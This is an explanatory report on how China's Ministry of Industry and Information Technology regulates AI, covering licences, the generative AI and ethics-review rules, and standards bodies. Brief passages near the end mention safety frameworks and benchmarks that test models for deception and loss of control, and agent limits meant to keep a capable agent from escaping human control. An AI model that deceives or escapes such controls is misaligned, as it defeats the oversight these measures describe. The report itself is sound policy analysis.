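# China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the regulation of the AI industry

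## What the ministry is and what powers it has

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the Chinese ministry responsible for manufacturing, telecommunications, electronics and software. It is under the State Council, China's cabinet, and ranks sixth among its departments. The government created MIIT in March 2008 to replace the Ministry of Information Industry, which had run telecommunications policy since 1998, and to oversee industry more broadly.

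The ministry's wide remit also includes overseeing the state tobacco monopoly, the agency for the defence industry and seven universities, and helping to manage the national fund that invests in semiconductor companies. In 2013 it convened a group of scholars and engineers whose report grew into Made in China 2025, the State Council's plan for upgrading manufacturing. The ministry is used to building industries up and took on AI as another one to develop, but it also regulates parts of the AI industry. Companies dealing with it therefore need to distinguish its legally binding requirements from its encouragement.

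### The ministry and its neighbours

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises the internet and data, is China's main AI regulator, rather than MIIT. The CAC is also the office, or permanent staff, of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. According to the analyst Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Xi Jinping used to chair that commission, and Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. CAC officials therefore work directly for one of the Party's top leaders, while MIIT reports through the State Council, where a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, oversees it.

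This is a difference of degree, since most ministries also report up to some Party commission, and Sheehan warns that outsiders can only make informed guesses about the politics between agencies. Still, the division of labour on AI is consistent with this difference. The CAC has led the writing and enforcement of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them. Sheehan similarly advises American diplomats to talk to the CAC about mandatory testing of advanced models and to MIIT about industrial applications and their standards.

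The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has also coordinated AI policy across the ministries since the debut of ChatGPT, though the leadership never announced this role. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds and plans research, and since a reorganisation in 2023 it has housed the office of a Party commission on science and technology.

### Four kinds of instrument

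MIIT influences companies mostly through four kinds of document. They can look alike because the ministry issues them all under its own name and often uses the same stern verbs, but their legal effects are very different.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows from ignoring it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Departmental rule**: a legally binding text that one or more ministries issue by order | Companies and individuals within its scope, and the officials who enforce it | Penalties under a law or State Council regulation; on the rule's own authority, a warning, public criticism or a limited fine | The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI |
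| **Normative document**: an official text that ministries issue by notice, ranking below a rule | Officials who apply it; companies where it spells out a duty that higher law already contains | No penalty of its own, though the penalty in the higher law may apply | The 2026 measures on AI ethics review |
| **Policy plan**: a guiding opinion or action plan with targets and tasks | Officials, as a work assignment; it creates no legal duty for companies | Nothing in law; a company may miss out on support | Action plans for computing infrastructure |
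| **Standard**: a technical specification, either national or for one industry | Everyone who makes or sells the product, if the standard is mandatory (GB); nobody by itself, if it is recommended (GB/T) or an industry standard | A ban on making, selling or importing the product if the standard is mandatory; otherwise nothing, unless a rule, a contract or the company's own public commitment makes it binding | Specifications for testing AI systems |

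A departmental rule is the strongest of the four instruments that the ministry can issue on its own, but the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), a decision on how ministries make rules, limits what it can do. Without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council, a departmental rule may not reduce anyone's rights, add to anyone's duties, or enlarge the powers of the ministry that issues it. MIIT therefore cannot give itself authority over AI models just by writing a rule about them. The rule needs a basis in a higher source, such as the Cybersecurity Law or the State Council's regulations on telecommunications.

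The same logic helps explain why several departments jointly sign Chinese AI rules. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), when a matter falls within the powers of more than one department, the departments either ask the State Council to regulate it or issue a rule together. Generative AI touches online content, telecommunications, industry and research. MIIT's name on a joint rule shows that part of the subject lies within its powers, but not that MIIT wrote the rule or will be the one to enforce it.

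The ministry is also limited in the fines its rules can set. Where no law or State Council regulation yet covers an offence, a departmental rule may set its own fine. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021) caps such fines at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), or 200,000 yuan where the offence concerns life and health or financial security and has done harm. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval. Fines of this size would matter to a small start-up but not to a large AI developer, which has more to fear from the heavier penalties in the laws to which a rule refers.

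Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), only laws, regulations and rules may create penalties, so a normative document cannot. *新行政处罚法理解与适用工作指引*, a guide to the revised law written by officials in Guangdong province for enforcement staff, says agencies must review the penalties they impose and stop imposing any that have no basis in a law, regulation or rule.

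A company that ignores a ministry notice can still be punished. Suppose a law requires companies to protect personal data, and a notice sets out what adequate protection involves. An inspector who finds a company falling short of the notice can punish it under the law, using the notice as a guide to what the law means. If the company sues over the penalty, it may also ask the court to examine the notice, because the notice is a normative document, which it could not do with a departmental rule.

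Officials can also press companies to change their behaviour without issuing a document. In the summer of 2021 MIIT opened a six-month campaign against unfair practices online, called in executives of the big internet companies and told them to stop blocking links to competitors' services. Another agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law, but a company that depends on MIIT for its licences has good reason to take the ministry's instructions seriously.

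Policy plans work through incentives. Local officials meet their targets by offering companies money, sites, recognition or a place in a pilot scheme. The ministry's work with small businesses is one example, and firms that want nothing from the ministry can ignore it. In MIIT's *全国中小企业工作座谈会在济南召开* (2026), a report on a meeting held in Jinan on 1 and 2 December, the ministry said that 2,345 companies had been added during the year to its "little giants", a title for specialised smaller firms. At a related conference in Jinan, the organisers launched a nationwide campaign to bring AI to small and medium-sized companies, and published an AI primer for them along with indicators for measuring how far a firm has digitised.

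### Telecommunications licences

MIIT's strongest power over many AI companies is telecommunications licensing, which is much older than the current AI rules. The State Council's Telecommunications Regulations of 2000 require a licence to run any telecommunications business in China. They distinguish basic services, which means running the networks, from value-added services, which companies provide over those networks. Most online businesses are in the value-added category. MIIT issues the value-added licence if a company operates in more than one province. If it operates in only one, the provincial communications administration, a local arm of the ministry, issues the licence.

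For a public website or app the usual document is the internet content provider licence, or ICP licence. The test is whether the service is commercial. A service that charges its users needs the licence, while a free, non-commercial one only has to register with the ministry. Chinese websites print the resulting number at the foot of the page, with the character 证 for a licence or 备 for a registration. (This registration is separate from filing, the process by which companies register algorithms and generative AI services with the cyberspace authorities. A chatbot may need both.)

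Applied to AI, the test gives fairly clear answers at the edges:

- A company that sells subscriptions to a chatbot over the internet needs an ICP licence.
- A company that rents out servers or cloud computing capacity needs a different value-added licence, the one for data centres.
- A manufacturer that runs a model inside its own factory needs neither, because it offers no telecommunications service to anyone. The same goes for a developer that sells software for customers to install on their own machines.

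The case is less clear for a developer that only sells other businesses access to its model through a programming interface. Whether this counts as a service that needs a license depends on how the authorities classify it, so a cautious company will ask them before launching.

The authorities can confiscate an unlicensed operator's earnings and fine it three to five times that amount. An AI service that took in 10 million yuan without the required licence would lose that revenue and face a fine of 30 to 50 million yuan. If the illegal income is below 50,000 yuan, the fine is 100,000 to 1 million yuan. In grave cases, the authorities can also order the business to suspend operations. A State Council regulation can set fines this large, but a departmental rule alone cannot.

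But officials reviewing a licence application look at such things as the applicant's capital, staff and security arrangements, not at how the model behaves. The licence therefore lets MIIT shut down an unlicensed chatbot, but gives it no obvious way to demand that a licensed one pass a safety test.

The ministry's supervision of apps has the same character. Since 2023 developers have had to register their apps with MIIT before app stores may carry them, and its inspectors regularly take action against apps that mishandle personal data or mislead users. Headlines in DoNews' *工信部*, a trade outlet's running file on the ministry, show the scale. For the third quarter of 2025, the ministry reported ordering corrections to 1,970 apps and removing 76 from stores. In March 2026 it named 24 apps and software components for violating users' rights and set a deadline for fixing the problems. One of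 the companies, the recruitment service Yupao Zhipin, said within days that it had removed the feature in question.

In the same month the ministry published a list of six dos and six don'ts on the security risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's computer. The list, as DoNews reported, urged users to install official versions, give the agent as few permissions as possible and run it in isolation from other systems. The ministry gave only advice on these agent-specific risks, whereas it issues orders with deadlines when apps collect personal data improperly.

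### Who handles AI inside the ministry

Several departments share responsibility for AI. The Science and Technology Department handles technical standards and research policy, including the ethics of AI research. The Information Technology Development Department covers the software industry, and the Electronic Information Department covers chips and other hardware. The Information and Communication Development Department handles computing infrastructure, and one of the two departments for industrial equipment has traditionally handled robots. The Information and Communication Management Bureau, which handles licences and apps, and the Cybersecurity Management Bureau have the most direct power over companies.

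The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, does much of the expert work, and the ministry relies on it heavily to draft rules and standards. Sheehan also counts CAICT among the bodies through which MIIT carries out testing, evaluation and certification, and notes that it belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025. CAICT is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone, but it has influence because companies that take part in its tests get to know the people who may help write the next standard.

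One of those people, Yu Xiaohui, is now a vice minister. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reported the appointment on 20 September 2026. Yu had earlier been president and deputy Party secretary of CAICT, according to CNR's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026). Li Lecheng became the ministry's Party secretary in February 2025 and minister that April, according to ifeng's *李乐成任安徽省委书记（图/简历）* (2026). On 23 September 2026 the Party's Central Committee announced Li's appointment as Party chief of Anhui province. On 6 November the legislature's standing committee removed Li as minister, and Xi Jinping put the decision into effect the same day with *中华人民共和国主席令（第九十一号）* (2026). The post was still vacant in early December. Ke Jixin, one of the vice ministers, chaired a ministry-wide meeting on 27 November, according to MIIT's *工业和信息化部召开警示教育会* (2026).

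## The rules on generative AI and ethics review, and who enforces them

Chinese AI companies face two main sets of rules. The CAC leads on the first, which applies when companies offer a service to the public. MIIT leads on the second, which applies when they research or develop a system that could raise ethical problems. MIIT is also named on the CAC's rules, but plays a much smaller part in them.

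### The generative AI rules

The CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, effective 15 August. *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, lists the other signatories as the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration. The measures are a departmental rule, so they bind companies directly.

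Article 2 limits the measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company or university that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. The duties therefore begin at release, and a developer could build a very capable model and use it internally for years without being subject to them. Offering a model through a programming interface counts as providing a service, so a developer is covered even if another company runs the app.

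Providers are responsible for what their systems generate, much as a publisher is for what it prints. They must use training data from lawful sources and protect what users type in. When they find illegal content, they must stop it and retrain the model to prevent more.

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to file their algorithms with the cyberspace authorities and carry out a security assessment. This category is broad, and a general chatbot open to anyone will normally fall within it. Under provisions that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and then submits the report to the authorities. Filing is formally a notification. But the CAC also requires models to be registered and tested before release, according to Sheehan,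 so filing a chatbot works much like applying for a permit.

Under Article 16, each department supervises generative AI within its existing duties and can write more detailed rules for its own sector. This gives MIIT no general authority over models. MIIT does keep its telecommunications licensing powers, because Article 23 requires providers to obtain any permit that other laws require. Under Article 19, providers must also cooperate when a department, including MIIT, inspects them within its remit, and must explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work.

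Laws such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law set the penalties for breaking the measures. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the responsible department can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the department can suspend the service.

Sheehan sums up the division of labour by calling the CAC "The Regulator" and MIIT "Tech Support". The CAC began testing AI systems to keep politically unwelcome content out of them, but over the past two years or so the agency has also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. Sheehan's labels fit the legal texts well, but they are an outsider's summary, and MIIT may have had more or less influence over a given rule than its place among the signatories suggests.

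### Other rules that MIIT has co-signed

MIIT has put its name to at least five other AI documents that the CAC led. Three are departmental rules.

| Subject | Date | Signatories besides the CAC | Kind of instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | Departmental rule |
| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and other synthetic media) | In force January 2023 | MIIT, Ministry of Public Security | Departmental rule |
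| Labelling of AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, National Radio and Television Administration | Normative document |
| Human-like companion services | In force July 2026 | NDRC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | Departmental rule |
| AI agents | Issued May 2026 | NDRC, MIIT | Policy plan |

The rule on recommendation algorithms created the filing system that the generative AI measures later borrowed. The rule covers feeds, search rankings, online shopping and the software that dispatches drivers and couriers. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI regulation by the law firm Han Kun, lists the rule's main requirements. For example, platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use what they know about customers to charge some of them unreasonable prices.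 The deep synthesis rule extends filing to the companies that supply the technology behind a service.

In April 2026 MIIT joined the CAC and three other departments in issuing a rule on AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and conversational style to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. These services must undergo safety assessments, include measures against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users. Ordinary customer service bots are exempt because they offer no continuing emotional interaction, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

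The document on agents is much less strict than the older rules. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. A company that builds agents would find its legal duties in the older rules.

The CAC also writes some rules alone, including draft measures on digital virtual humans. According to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), these measures fill a gap between the rules on companion chatbots and those on robots. MIIT takes the lead on ethics review, which the paper treats as the basis for all of these rules.

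### How ethics review works

MIIT and nine other bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC and MOST, issued the measures on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026, with immediate effect, and made them public in early April. They build on the 2023 general measures for ethics review in science and technology, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

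The ethics measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, whether or not the public will ever use the result. They therefore apply to internal projects that the generative AI rules leave out, if those projects may pose such risks.

The person in charge of a project first applies to the company's own ethics committee, describing the project's aims, funding, data, algorithms, testing and intended users. The application must also include a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed commitment to research ethics. The draft of August 2025, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), would have required applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as those of intended use. The final version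 mentions only the expected use. That is a loss, because some of the worst possible uses of a powerful model are ones its developer never intended.

Under the 2023 measures, an ethics committee has at least seven members, some from outside the organisation. For AI, it must include specialists in the technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend a full review meeting. A company with no committee, or an inadequate one, hires an ethics service centre, which a province or ministry sets up within an existing institution.

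The committee considers six criteria, which MIIT and its partners set out in Article 15:

- human well-being, including whether the benefits justify the risks;
- fairness, including the choice of training data and safeguards against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", meaning software that drives workers too hard;
- controllability and trustworthiness, such as whether the system copes with extreme situations and users can intervene;
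- transparency and explainability;
- accountability, mainly through logs that let someone trace what happened;
- privacy.

The committee has 30 days from accepting an application to approve the project, ask for changes and a new review, or reject it. Complicated cases can take longer. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee. Two members can review a low-risk project or a minor change by a simplified procedure, but any objection or disagreement requires a full meeting. In a public emergency, a review should normally take no more than 72 hours.

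Three types of project need an expert review after the committee has given its preliminary approval. MIIT, in its explanation of the measures, describes them as:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and apps that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

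Companies owned by the central government apply to the ministry responsible for them. Everyone else applies to the department that the provincial government has put in charge. The ministry or department convenes a panel of experts to check whether the committee's preliminary opinion follows the rules and is reasonable, and replies within another 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion.

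Approved projects also need follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months, or every six months for the three listed types. The committee can suspend or end a project if its risks have changed. If the risks of a listed project change greatly, it has to go through both reviews again.

### Who is in charge of ethics review

Article 29 makes MOST responsible for guiding ethics oversight across all of science and technology, and makes MIIT, together with other departments, responsible for AI. Sheehan notes that MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews, but MIIT took over for the AI measures. The two ministries jointly decide which projects are on the expert review list and can change it as the technology develops. MIIT also leads on interpreting the measures. This gives it considerable influence over the system, but few individual projects will reach it because provincial departments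 handle most private companies.

MIIT has taken on a similar role internationally. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that the ministry helped guide a plan released in Shanghai in July. The plan calls on other countries to manage ethical risks throughout an AI system's life, but it creates no duties for companies.

Article 26 divides responsibility between MIIT's system and the CAC's. A project is exempt from expert review if it already has to go through registration, filing or a permit under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and that process includes compliance with ethical requirements. MIIT presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption also leaves the CAC to oversee much of the second type on the expert review list, since a model that can mobilise public opinion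 will usually need filing once it becomes a public service. It does not cover the company's own ethics review or the follow-ups.

The measures let algorithm filing replace one stage of ethics review, but do not make ethics review a condition of filing. Some commentary reverses this relationship. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), for example, incorrectly describes proof of ethics review as a requirement for filing an algorithm.

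Enforcement is the weakest part of MIIT's system. Because the ethics measures are a normative document, they carry no penalties of their own. Article 32 instead refers officials to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. The last matters most because it already requires companies to carry out ethics reviews. It also lets authorities order corrections to research that violates ethics, confiscate illegal earnings and recover public funding, among other things. A company that skips its review therefore risks serious penalties if it also leaks personal data, but less if the project is privately funded and it has broken no other rules.

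### The pilot

On 9 May 2026 MIIT announced a trial of the new system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the trial would start in provinces with national pilot zones for AI innovation. Each province was to nominate one or two cities, and the trial ran from 1 June to 30 November, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The cities were to set up committees and service centres, test the review procedure and turn what they learned into technical standards. MIIT would check progress every month.

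Provinces also had to arrange at least three expert reviews during the six months. That is a very low target for provinces chosen for their AI industries, which suggests MIIT was still testing whether the procedure worked. The rewards for doing well are public recognition, favourable policies and funding, as is typical of a policy plan.

In late August, vice minister Xin Guobin said only that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). The pilot had just ended in early December, and there was no sign yet of a published evaluation.

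### One company, three products

Suppose a private company makes a chatbot for the public, a model it uses only in its own factory, and a control system that runs a chemical plant with almost no human involvement.

The chatbot falls mainly under the CAC. The company has to file it, complete the security assessment and follow the content rules. If the chatbot acts as a friend or partner, the companion rule also applies. MIIT becomes involved through the telecommunications licence if the company charges for the service. The company's ethics committee should also review the chatbot's development, since a mass-market chatbot could plausibly sway public opinion. But the company can argue that Article 26 exempts it from the expert review. This argument looks strong because the generative AI measures already require providers to respect social morality and ethics, although the ethics measures do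 not name the filings that qualify for the exemption.

The factory model needs neither filing nor a telecommunications licence. Whether it needs an ethics review depends on what it does. A model that spots scratches on metal parts poses little threat to human dignity or public order, so the company could reasonably conclude that the ethics measures do not apply, or use the simplified procedure to be safe. If the factory also uses a model to set the pace of work and assign shifts, the committee should look at it closely, because the fairness criterion covers algorithmic exploitation. No outside authority would normally see either model.

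For the chemical plant's control system, MIIT's measures matter most. The system offers nothing to the public, so the generative AI rules do not apply and there is no filing to replace expert review. Because the system is highly autonomous and operates in a dangerous setting, the company must get its committee's preliminary approval, apply to the provincial department for expert review and repeat the follow-up every six months. If a company owned by the central government built the same system, it would apply to a ministry instead. The plant would still be subject to ordinary safety law, which has its own inspectors and penalties.

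### Can companies review themselves?

An obvious objection to ethics review is that companies are judging their own work. The company appoints the committee and pays for its staff and offices, and a committee that blocked an important product would be under great pressure to reverse its decision. The measures require companies to protect the committee's independence but don't specify how.

Expert review is a good safeguard for the projects that get it, because the panel comes from outside, a public authority organises it, and the committee must base its decision on the panel's conclusions. The final measures also bar a service centre from doing both the initial review and the expert review of the same project, which the 2025 draft did not. But the panel's job is to check the committee's opinion, and it relies heavily on documents the company has written, so it may miss a danger that the company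 left out.

The follow-up duty helps less, because the same committee reviews the project again. Companies must do this every six or 12 months, which is useful when a system's behaviour or its users change. They must also register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and file annual reports, so officials can at least notice when a large AI developer has registered nothing.

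A bigger gap is that the company decides whether its project is on the list. The maker of the chemical plant's control system could avoid the expert review by calling it an assistant to the human operators rather than a highly autonomous system. The measures provide no routine official check on that description. Officials would probably learn of a false description through the complaint channels that Article 31 requires, or after an accident.

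## The AI standards system

The ethics measures require AI systems to be fair and controllable, but don't specify how to measure either. Chinese regulators often leave such details to technical standards, which set out things like test methods, file formats and minimum performance levels. Most are officially voluntary, but companies often have good reasons to follow them.

### How a standard comes to govern companies

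The Standardization Administration, part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, issues China's national standards, but other bodies do most of the drafting. Ministries and other central departments propose mandatory standards, and technical committees of officials, researchers and company engineers typically draft them, collect comments and review the results. MIIT can issue industry standards on its own.

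The Standardization Administration (国家标准委, 2026) ordered work on 29 new or revised mandatory standards, led by one on basic safety requirements for AI agents. It told State Council departments and technical committees to organise the drafting, comments and review, and to keep strictly to the schedule.

One mandatory standard already in force is GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content. The CAC's office proposed it and manages it, and the Standardization Administration issued it in February 2025. It took effect that September together with the labelling measures. The duty to label comes from the older rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, as the legal blog Inside Privacy (2025) explains, and the 2025 documents specify how to carry it out. The requirements are very concrete, as the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on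 AI generated content labeling* shows:

- An image needs a text label at its edge or in a corner, with characters at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. On a picture of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels, that means 50 pixels.
- A video needs a label on its opening frame that stays visible for at least two seconds.
- An audio clip needs a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".
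- The file's metadata must name the provider, give the content a unique number and record whether AI definitely, possibly or only suspectedly made it.

Geopolitechs argues that such instructions can matter more to compliance staff than the law itself. Its *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the CAC, has also credited the standard and its guides with making the labelling rules workable. Yu is describing the agency's own system, and its labels are easy to remove. Anyone can crop off a corner label or take a screenshot that leaves out the metadata. Still, a company can check its product against the standard before release, and an inspector can repeat the check.

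GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative AI Services for Cybersecurity Technologies Basic safety requirements* (2025), is only a recommended standard. It covers training data, the model itself and the provider's safety measures. Its methods for assessing safety are in an appendix for reference, according to CSET's translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. But the standard gives providers a ready-made way to do the security assessment that the generative AI measures require. A provider that prefers its own method may have to persuade the CAC that the method is as good as the standard's.

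A recommended standard can also gain force through procurement. If a hospital writes one into a tender for diagnostic software, the contract requires the winning bidder to meet it. Buyers can also ask for a certificate from a testing body, and governments can make support depend on a standard. In May 2026 MIIT and two other departments released GB/Z 177-2026, which grades how intelligent AI devices are, as CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* (2026) reported. The letters GB/Z mark a non-mandatory guidance document. According to 钛媒体's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*, a brief from a Chinese technology news site, the grading helps expose "pseudo-intelligent" products and provides a basis for deciding what counts as a smart device under industrial support policies.

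### The 2024 guidelines and their results

In June 2024 MIIT, the CAC's office, the NDRC and the Standardization Administration issued a plan for the AI standards China should write. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) divides these standards into seven parts.

| Part | What the standards cover |
|---|---|
| Basic common standards | Terminology, system architecture, testing, management, environmental impact |
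| Basic support | Data, chips, sensors, computing centres, development software |
| Key technologies | Machine learning, large models, speech, computer vision, agents |
| Products and services | Robots, vehicles, mobile devices, digital humans |
| Manufacturing | AI in design, trial production, factory work, marketing and management |
| Industry applications | Cities, farming, energy, finance, education, healthcare and other fields |
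| Safety and governance | Security of data, algorithms and models; content labels; fairness, explainability and ethics review |

The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, so much of what Chinese documents call AI safety would count as cybersecurity elsewhere. The safety part of the guidelines has no entry for loss of human control.

As a policy plan, the guidelines only tell officials to "guide" companies towards following standards. Under their targets for 2026, China was to produce more than 50 new national and industry standards and help write at least 20 international ones. More than 1,000 companies were to apply and promote standards.

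China has very probably met the first target. The Standardization Administration counted more than 40 national AI standards published between the start of 2025 and June 2026, 钛媒体 reported. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports that MIIT's committee had issued another 23 industry standards by April 2026. That makes more than 60, not counting any national standards from the second half of 2024.

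The international target was easy to reach because it only required participation. In November 2026 an official at the market regulator said China was leading work on 29 basic international AI standards and coordinating work on 49 for particular industries (付, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, 2026). Many of these projects may be unfinished, but some are complete, including a 2024 standard on data quality that China led.

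The company target is harder to check. MIIT's committee alone has over 1,000 member organisations, but joining a committee doesn't show that a company follows its standards.

In August 2026, vice minister Xin Guobin said China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, Xinhua reported. This figure is not directly comparable with the target of 50, which covers new national and industry standards. Xin gave no starting date and did not explain what makes a standard "key". The Chinese version, 新华网's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026), describes the standards as "successfully developed", which could include some that await publication. Xin was probably giving a running total, since a database that MIIT's committee released at the end of 2025 already held about 200 Chinese AI standards, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

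Neither count measures how many companies use the standards or how demanding the standards are. MIIT still sets numerical targets, and its latest draft plan proposes at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

### Who writes the standards

MIIT announced its AI Standardization Technical Committee, known as MIIT/TC1, in December 2024. Its 41 members included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode (2024). Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* reported that it was the ministry's first standardization committee and held its first meeting on 27 December. The committee, which writes industry standards, had eight working groups and 261 standards under early research or formally proposed by April 2026, according to SESEC.

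An older subcommittee, SC42, works under the Standardization Administration and writes mostly general national standards for AI. It had developed more than 80 standards by July 2025 and has considerable influence in the corresponding international committee. SESEC expects SC42 may compete with MIIT's committee.

The main body for AI safety standards is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC. In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group, WG9, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, CAICT, a police research institute and a security testing centre, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Wei Kai, the vice-chair from CAICT, is also secretary-general of MIIT's committee, so the two systems are connected despite having different parent agencies.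 Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that more than 200 organisations sent people to WG9's meeting in May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards.

TC260 has also done the most on frontier risks, the dangers posed by the most capable AI systems, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is a voluntary document that describes such risks and ways to manage them. Version 2.0, from September 2025, showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). That version also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control (China Daily, 2025). By late September 2026 TC260 had released version 3.0.

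The framework guides the writing of standards but is not a standard that companies can be tested against. WG9's standards so far deal mainly with more immediate risks. TC260's priorities for 2026 include grading the security of AI applications, companion chatbots, agents, safety guardrails and personal data. In July the group also discussed guidance for six sectors, including finance, health and education. This fits the view in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese regulators still care mainly about information security and politically sensitive content.

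Standards for agents could address both concerns. A TC260 report proposes eight, mostly for practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A company might adopt such limits to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, but they would also make it somewhat harder for a more capable agent to escape control.

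WG9 is also discussing the planned mandatory standard for agents, and standard setters have published draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, MLex reported in *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. If the final mandatory standard limits agents' autonomy, companies will have to comply.

MIIT's committee could also write standards on frontier risks, since its remit includes AI risk, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). Its main topics so far have been robots, large-model evaluation, the definition of the AI industry and general safety governance.

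### Testing and voluntary commitments

MIIT's testing work comes closer to addressing frontier risks. In 2024, CAICT launched an AI safety benchmark that tested whether models produced harmful content, resisted attacks and worked safely in applications. In February 2026 it released version 2.0, which adds tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse, and tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance.

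The published results cover much less. The 2025 results covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT's tests for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when the institute would test and report on the rest. CAICT has also usually left companies' names out of its results, so customers can't use the results to avoid unsafe products.

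The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance links MIIT with companies. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister, chairs its strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments in an effort led by the alliance. After the agent OpenClaw spread through China, the alliance began collecting good practices from cloud providers and running security tests.

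These commitments are voluntary, but they may influence later requirements. The alliance, MIIT's committee and a communications standards association plan to work together to turn early research into industry standards. Companies that help define good practice now may find it easier to comply if a standard later incorporates it.

### Adoption and safety

As an industry ministry, MIIT has reasons to favour standards that help companies sell AI. The 2024 guidelines describe their goal as "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry", and only one of their seven parts is about safety. In December 2025 MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, called on the committee to use standards to speed up technological progress, new products and the growth of the industry, according to SESEC. Large AI developers also sit on the committee and are unlikely to want a test that their own products would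 fail.

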